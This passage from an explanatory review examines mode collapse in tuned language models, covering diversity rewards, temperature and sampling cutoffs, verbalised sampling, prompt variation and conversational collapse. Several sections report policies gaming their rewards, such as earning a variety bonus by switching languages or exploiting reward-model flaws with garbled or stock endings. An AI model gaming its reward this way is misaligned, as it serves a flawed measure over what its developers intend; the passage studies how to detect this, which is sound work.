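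### Bonuses for variety

Rewarding variety directly gives the policy another imperfect measure to exploit. Li, Zhang and colleagues' model, for example, earned its variety reward by switching languages. How the variety and quality scores are combined affects how much the policy can gain this way. Suppose nonsense scores 0 for quality and 1 for distinctness, while a sound but common answer scores 0.7 and 0.2. Adding the scores puts the nonsense ahead, by 1.0 to 0.9. Multiplying them, as DARLING does, gives the nonsense 0 and the common answer 0.14, provided that the quality measure correctly scores the nonsense at 0.

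Methods that favour rare answers depend even more on the quality score. MARA aims to make every text above a reward threshold equally likely, which removes the reference model's preference for ordinary language. If a reward model wrongly passes 990 garbled texts along with ten good ones, the ideal MARA policy produces garbled text 99% of the time. Ordinary KL-penalised training would keep the garbled texts as rare, relative to good texts with the same scores, as they were in the reference model. DivPO carries a similar risk when it favours the most unusual of the high-scoring answers, since some of these will have scored highly only because the reward model misjudged them.

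The experiments so far do not show that this is a serious problem at ordinary levels of optimisation. In the chat test by GX-Chen and colleagues, MARA's answers scored higher than GRPO's on a second reward model not used in training. But two reward models can miss the same flaws, so human ratings would be a better check.

### Variety as a warning sign

A sharp fall in variety would have revealed both early cases. Pooling one answer to each of a hundred prompts would have shown a hundred weddings in one case and "pls halp" at the end of most summaries in the other. This check is easy to run and does not rely on the reward model. Janus suspected that a model under increasing optimisation first acquires separate stock endings for different prompts, which later merge into one. If so, per-input diversity would fall first, and weddings on every prompt would appear late.

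A fall in per-input diversity does not by itself show that anything has gone wrong, because diversity also falls when a model stops making errors. Variety can also hold steady while a policy exploits the reward. The first heavy-tailed policy in the table above behaves normally 99% of the time, so its average variety would hardly change, and sixteen answers to a prompt would have only a 15% chance of including an exploit. Falling variety is a good reason to read samples and collect new human ratings. If the reward continues to rise while those ratings fall, the policy is exploiting a flaw. Developers can also look for exploits directly. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), for example, assesses specification gaming (another name for reward hacking), cheating and overreach.

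A measure of variety is also less useful as a warning once a model has been trained to optimise it. A developer who uses a classifier to reward distinct answers can no longer rely on that classifier to detect collapse, and needs another measure that was not used in training.

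## Recovering variety through prompts and sampling

A model that answers nearly every request for a random number with 42 may have lost the ability to give other numbers, or it may still have that ability but rarely use it under an ordinary prompt. If the model can still produce other numbers, a user can recover them by changing the prompt or the sampling settings. Otherwise, only further training will restore them.

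### The limits of temperature

Raising the temperature works when several good tokens already have moderate probabilities, but fails when one token has nearly all the probability. Suppose a model is about to name a grey cat. "Smoky" has a probability of 99.9%, nine other good names have 0.01% each, and 100,000 unsuitable tokens have one in a billion each.

| Temperature | "Smoky" | Nine other good names together | Unsuitable tokens together |
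|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 99.9% | 0.09% | 0.01% |
| 1.2 | 99.3% | 0.4% | 0.3% |
| 1.5 | 89.3% | 1.7% | 8.9% |
| 2 | 23.5% | 2.1% | 74.4% |

The combined probability of the nine good names stays below 3% at every temperature. Each is far more likely than any one unsuitable token, but the unsuitable tokens outnumber them by more than ten thousand to one. The chance of drawing an unsuitable token also grows with the length of the text. If 20 positions had the same probabilities as this one, only 15% of texts at temperature 1.5 would be free of unsuitable tokens.

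A cutoff would solve the problem here, because the software could keep the ten most likely tokens and then raise the temperature freely. But in a study of 14 models, *Sampling More, Getting Less*, Banayeeanzade, Yang and colleagues (2026) found good and bad tokens mixed together far down the ranking. They labeled a token good or bad by letting the model finish the text from that point and having a judge model rate the result. When 80% of the tokens a cutoff kept had to be good, even the best cutoffs kept only a small share of all the good tokens, and larger models did not reliably do better. Because such losses multiply with each token, a cutoff that keeps 80% of the good tokens at each of ten steps keeps only 11% of the good texts.

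Models differ widely in how much their answers worsen as the sampling temperature rises. In *Many Solutions, One Answer* (2026), raising the temperature by 0.5 cut the share of valid answers by 87 percentage points for an OLMo model and 91 for gpt-oss-20b, but did not change it for Qwen3-1.7B. *Don't Repeat Yourself* (2026) reports a model that did best on programming problems at a temperature of 2.6, solving 91% of them at least once in repeated attempts, though its results dropped steeply near 3.0. Even at 2.6, its correct programs were much more alike in structure than those of a version fine-tuned for variety.

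Adjusting the temperature until a model's output is as varied as its training text does not guarantee the same kind of variety. Wu and Farnia found that OLMo's continuations matched the entropy of its training text at a temperature of about 1.9 but still had a different distribution.

### Verbalised sampling

Zhang and colleagues, who attribute much of mode collapse to typicality bias, propose verbalised sampling, a prompting method that asks the model for several answers at once. The prompt that The Decoder reprinted tells the model to write five responses, give each a numerical probability, and sample them at random from the full distribution. The user can keep all five or have software draw one, either with equal chances or weighted by the stated probabilities. Another version asks only for responses with a probability below a set threshold, and lower thresholds give more variety.

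The idea is that a collapsed model returns the most likely output for any prompt. It would answer every request for a coffee joke with the same joke, but a request for five jokes would produce five.

The table shows averages across models including GPT-4.1, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude 4 Sonnet. The first three columns give embedding distance as a percentage. The last gives the share of all correct answers that appeared in 100 responses to questions such as "Name a US state".

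| Request | Poems | Stories | Jokes | Correct answers found |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One answer | 11.4 | 22.2 | 30.0 | 10% |
| A list | 18.3 | 29.6 | 58.8 | 64% |
| A list with probabilities | 21.9 | 34.7 | 62.5 | 67% |

Verbalised sampling raised variety in creative writing by a factor of 1.6 to 2.1, but asking for a plain list, without probabilities, produced 59% of that gain for stories, 89% for jokes and 95% for the questions. The probabilities made more difference in human ratings of stories. On a scale from 1 to 4, raters scored the variety of stories at 2.74 for single requests, 2.76 for lists and 3.06 for verbalised sampling.

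An independent test was less favourable to verbalised sampling. *No Single Best Model for Diversity* (2026) compared the original verbalised sampling prompt with a simple instruction to generate all the answers. With up to 100 answers per question, the simple instruction covered 92.4% of the correct answers for an 8-billion-parameter Llama model and 92.8% for GPT-4o, while verbalised sampling covered 89.3% and 77.6%, respectively.

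Zhang and colleagues also tried the method on tasks where variety has a practical use. In one, models played people being asked to donate to charity. With verbalised sampling, their donations were closer to those of real participants. In another, GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash wrote 1,000 competition mathematics questions for training smaller models. The smaller models averaged 36.1% on three benchmarks after training on questions from verbalised sampling, compared with 34.3% for questions from plain lists and 30.6% for questions requested one at a time. Without this training they scored 32.8%, so the repetitive questions requested one at a time made them worse.

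The method makes the model generate five stories even when the user wants only one. The standard prompt lowered quality somewhat, more so in smaller models, and very long lists lowered it further. Larger models gained 1.5 to 2 times as much variety as smaller ones, and versions of the method that added written reasoning or several rounds of requests improved their quality. On the questions with many correct answers, the share of correct responses fell from 100% to 96%, a small drop given that the responses included nearly seven times as many different correct answers.

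### Models that can describe but not sample

In *Instruction-Tuned Language Models Cannot Sample from Distributions They Can Describe*, Jang, Kim and Lee (2026) compared what a model can list with what it produces one answer at a time. They told GPT-4o which options to choose from and how often to choose each, then called it 200 times at temperature 1. Asked to pick evenly among the numbers 1 to 5, it gave the same number in 94.3% of calls. Asked for A 70% of the time and B 30%, it gave A every time. When they swapped the percentages, it gave B every time. The instruction evidently affected the model's choice, but the model always gave the 70% option instead of giving it 70% of the time.

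Its probabilities show why temperature cannot help. For the 70–30 request, the log-probabilities of the two options differed by more than 14, which makes one over a million times as likely as the other. A temperature $T$ divides that difference by $T$, so restoring a 70–30 split from a gap of 14 requires

$$T=\frac{14}{\log(0.7/0.3)}\approx 17$$

Stating the desired percentages in the prompt widened the log-probability gap from 6.5 to 14.75. Even at a temperature of 2, the highest OpenAI's interface allows, B would appear less than once in 1,000 calls.

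The same model came much closer to the target distribution when it could answer in one call with a list of 20 choices or a table of probabilities. The average total variation distance from the target was 0.03, compared with 0.52 for single answers. But the prompt had already stated the target, so the model could produce a correct table largely by copying it.

Opinion surveys are a harder test because the model has to supply the percentages itself. Jang and colleagues took 100 questions from Pew Research Center surveys and had GPT-4o answer each as 100 different people, described by traits such as age, income and party. The distance between its answers and the real survey results was 0.46. Asking once for the whole population's answers reduced the distance to 0.22, and verbalised sampling did about equally well. In a repeated test, 57% of person-question pairs produced the same answer in all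 50 calls. Choosing simulated people to match the actual respondents did not help.

GPT-4o also listed its 20 choices in almost the same order each time, so the list was not equivalent to 20 random draws. When Jang and colleagues shortened the list to one item, the loss of variety returned. Someone who requests five jokes and always takes the first may therefore keep getting the same joke, so other software has to choose from the list at random.

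Other instruction-tuned models behaved similarly, but to different degrees. When asked for a number from 1 to 100, Claude Sonnet 4.5 returned 47 in all 200 calls. GPT-5.4 returned 59 different numbers, and the most common, 73, made up only 11% of its answers.

### Changing the question

Varying the prompt can also add randomness. Jang and colleagues simulated survey respondents who each had to give their own answer. For each call to the model, they shuffled the answer options, reworded the question and changed where the description of the person appeared. This cut the distance between the simulated and real survey answers from 0.46 to 0.36. The differences between simulated Democrats and Republicans also moved closer to the real ones, so the added variety was more than noise. Changing only spaces, punctuation and opening words had almost no effect.

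Related methods have had partial success. *Many Solutions, One Answer* randomised how a symbolic problem was presented and broadened the answers by 23 to 25 percentage points more than verbalised sampling did. In *Language of Thought Shapes Output Diversity in Large Language Models* (2026), a model reasoning in a mixture of languages at temperature 1 produced about as much variety as it did reasoning in English at temperature 2. *AI as a Tool for Simulation-Based Experiments in Literary Studies* (2026) gave the model a different author biography for each piece of fiction. The average similarity between texts fell from 0.682 to 0.580, but the texts still did not cover the same range as human fiction of the same genre.

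### Stories that stay alike

There have also been clear failures in fiction. In *Do Large Language Models Always Tell The Same Stories?*, Thennal D K and Hatzel (2026) used 44 prompts from a Reddit writing forum to compare human stories of 200 to 300 words with stories by ten models. In each comparison, a judge decided which of two candidate stories had a narrative more similar to that of a reference story. When the reference and one candidate were written by different people, the judge chose the human candidate only 30.8% of the time. When one of the larger models wrote both the reference and a candidate, the judge usually chose that candidate 80% to 90% of the time.

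In a test of negative prompting, each model's prompt contained all the earlier stories, including those by other models in its group, and an instruction to write something as different as possible. Stories by the same model became less alike, but model stories remained much closer to one another than to human ones.

One study tested three successive versions of OLMo 3 7B at temperatures from 0.2 to 1.0. Across that range, the win rate of the SFT version's own stories fell from 99.2% to 76.9%. The win rates for the versions with further preference and reward training hardly changed, as one would expect if that training had concentrated their probabilities more.

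These tests may have missed some improvement. Their judge chose the closer story without rating how close it was, so model stories could become less alike without changing the result, as long as human stories remained further away. The judge was a small model that agreed with human annotators 77% of the time. Thennal D K and Hatzel did not test temperatures above 1 or verbalised sampling.

### Models in conversation

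In *Multi-LLM Systems Exhibit Robust Semantic Collapse*, Kong, Lai and colleagues (2026) had three copies of a model talk for 200 to 1,000 rounds with no set topic. The copies' vocabulary kept growing, but the embeddings of their conversation soon stopped moving away from their starting point. Reddit discussions ranged more widely than model conversations on the same topics.

The researchers tried thirteen kinds of intervention, including changing the prompts, lengthening replies, mixing different models, removing memory and adding random disturbances every 30 rounds. None reliably restored variety of meaning. Raising the temperature from 0 to 2 multiplied Phi-4's vocabulary by about 36, but the distance its conversations travelled fell from 0.15 to 0.02. Reinforcement learning with a reward for variety made separate conversations differ, but only because each broke down into its own repeated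 nonsense.

A single model continuing its own text levelled off in a similar way. Kong and colleagues therefore suspect a feedback loop in which a model keeps picking up whatever already dominates the conversation. This problem differs from giving the same answer in separate chats, and it could also affect a model whose answers vary widely between chats. Most conditions had only three runs per model, so the experiment could have missed moderate improvements. The thirteen interventions did not include verbalised sampling.

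### How much of the base model's range survives

The evidence that variety survives post-training is strongest for short answers. A model that repeatedly says "California" when asked for a US state, but names most of the other states when asked for a list, can still produce those answers. For longer texts, the best evidence comes from the Tülu 3 70B models. Zhang and colleagues measured a variety score of 45.4% for poems by the base model. After SFT and DPO, ordinary prompts gave 10.8%, which is 24% of the base model's score, while verbalised sampling gave about 30%, which is 67% of it.

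The tuned model can therefore write a wider range of poems than it does with the ordinary prompt. But the score measures only how much the poems differ from one another, not whether the tuned model can still write the poems that the base model wrote. The missing third could reflect a loss of useful range or only the loss of bad poems.

Two other results suggest that prompting does not recover all the lost variety. When Karouzos and colleagues made OLMo 3 skip its written reasoning, its answers still varied little on most tasks. *Not All Layers Need Tuning* (2026) reports that restoring some of the original pretrained layers in tuned models increased the variety of correct answers even when the prompt already used verbalised sampling, so that prompt had evidently not recovered all of the base model's variety.

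A model that can describe a distribution accurately may still be unable to reproduce it in its writing. For example, it may correctly report that 30% of people oppose a policy but be unable to write thirty convincing letters from opponents. For fiction, there is no comparison with the base model, because Thennal D K and Hatzel left that model out after it failed to write coherent stories. Their results show that tuned models have a narrower range than people, but the same may be true of the base model. If the base model never had the range, retraining on more human data is a better remedy than a new prompt.

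### Which uses need variety

Someone who asks a model for one bedtime story may never notice that it writes the same story every time. The repetition matters to a person who asks every night, or to a magazine that receives thousands of submissions written with the same model.

The answers in a simulated survey should vary as much as the real population's answers do, and no more. For a population estimate, asking the model once for the percentages takes less compute and is more accurate than simulating a hundred respondents. A simulation in which people react to one another still needs individual answers.

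Repeated attempts at a hard problem help only if they differ. *PRISM* (2026) makes this point about finding rare but better solutions, and *Forty Shades of Blue* (2026) makes the same point about trying different strategies for a mathematical proof.

For questions of fact, however, variety among the answers usually means error. Zhang and colleagues found no loss of accuracy on a test of common-sense knowledge, but asking a model for five possible dates of one battle will produce at least four wrong ones. A low temperature and a single answer are better for such questions.
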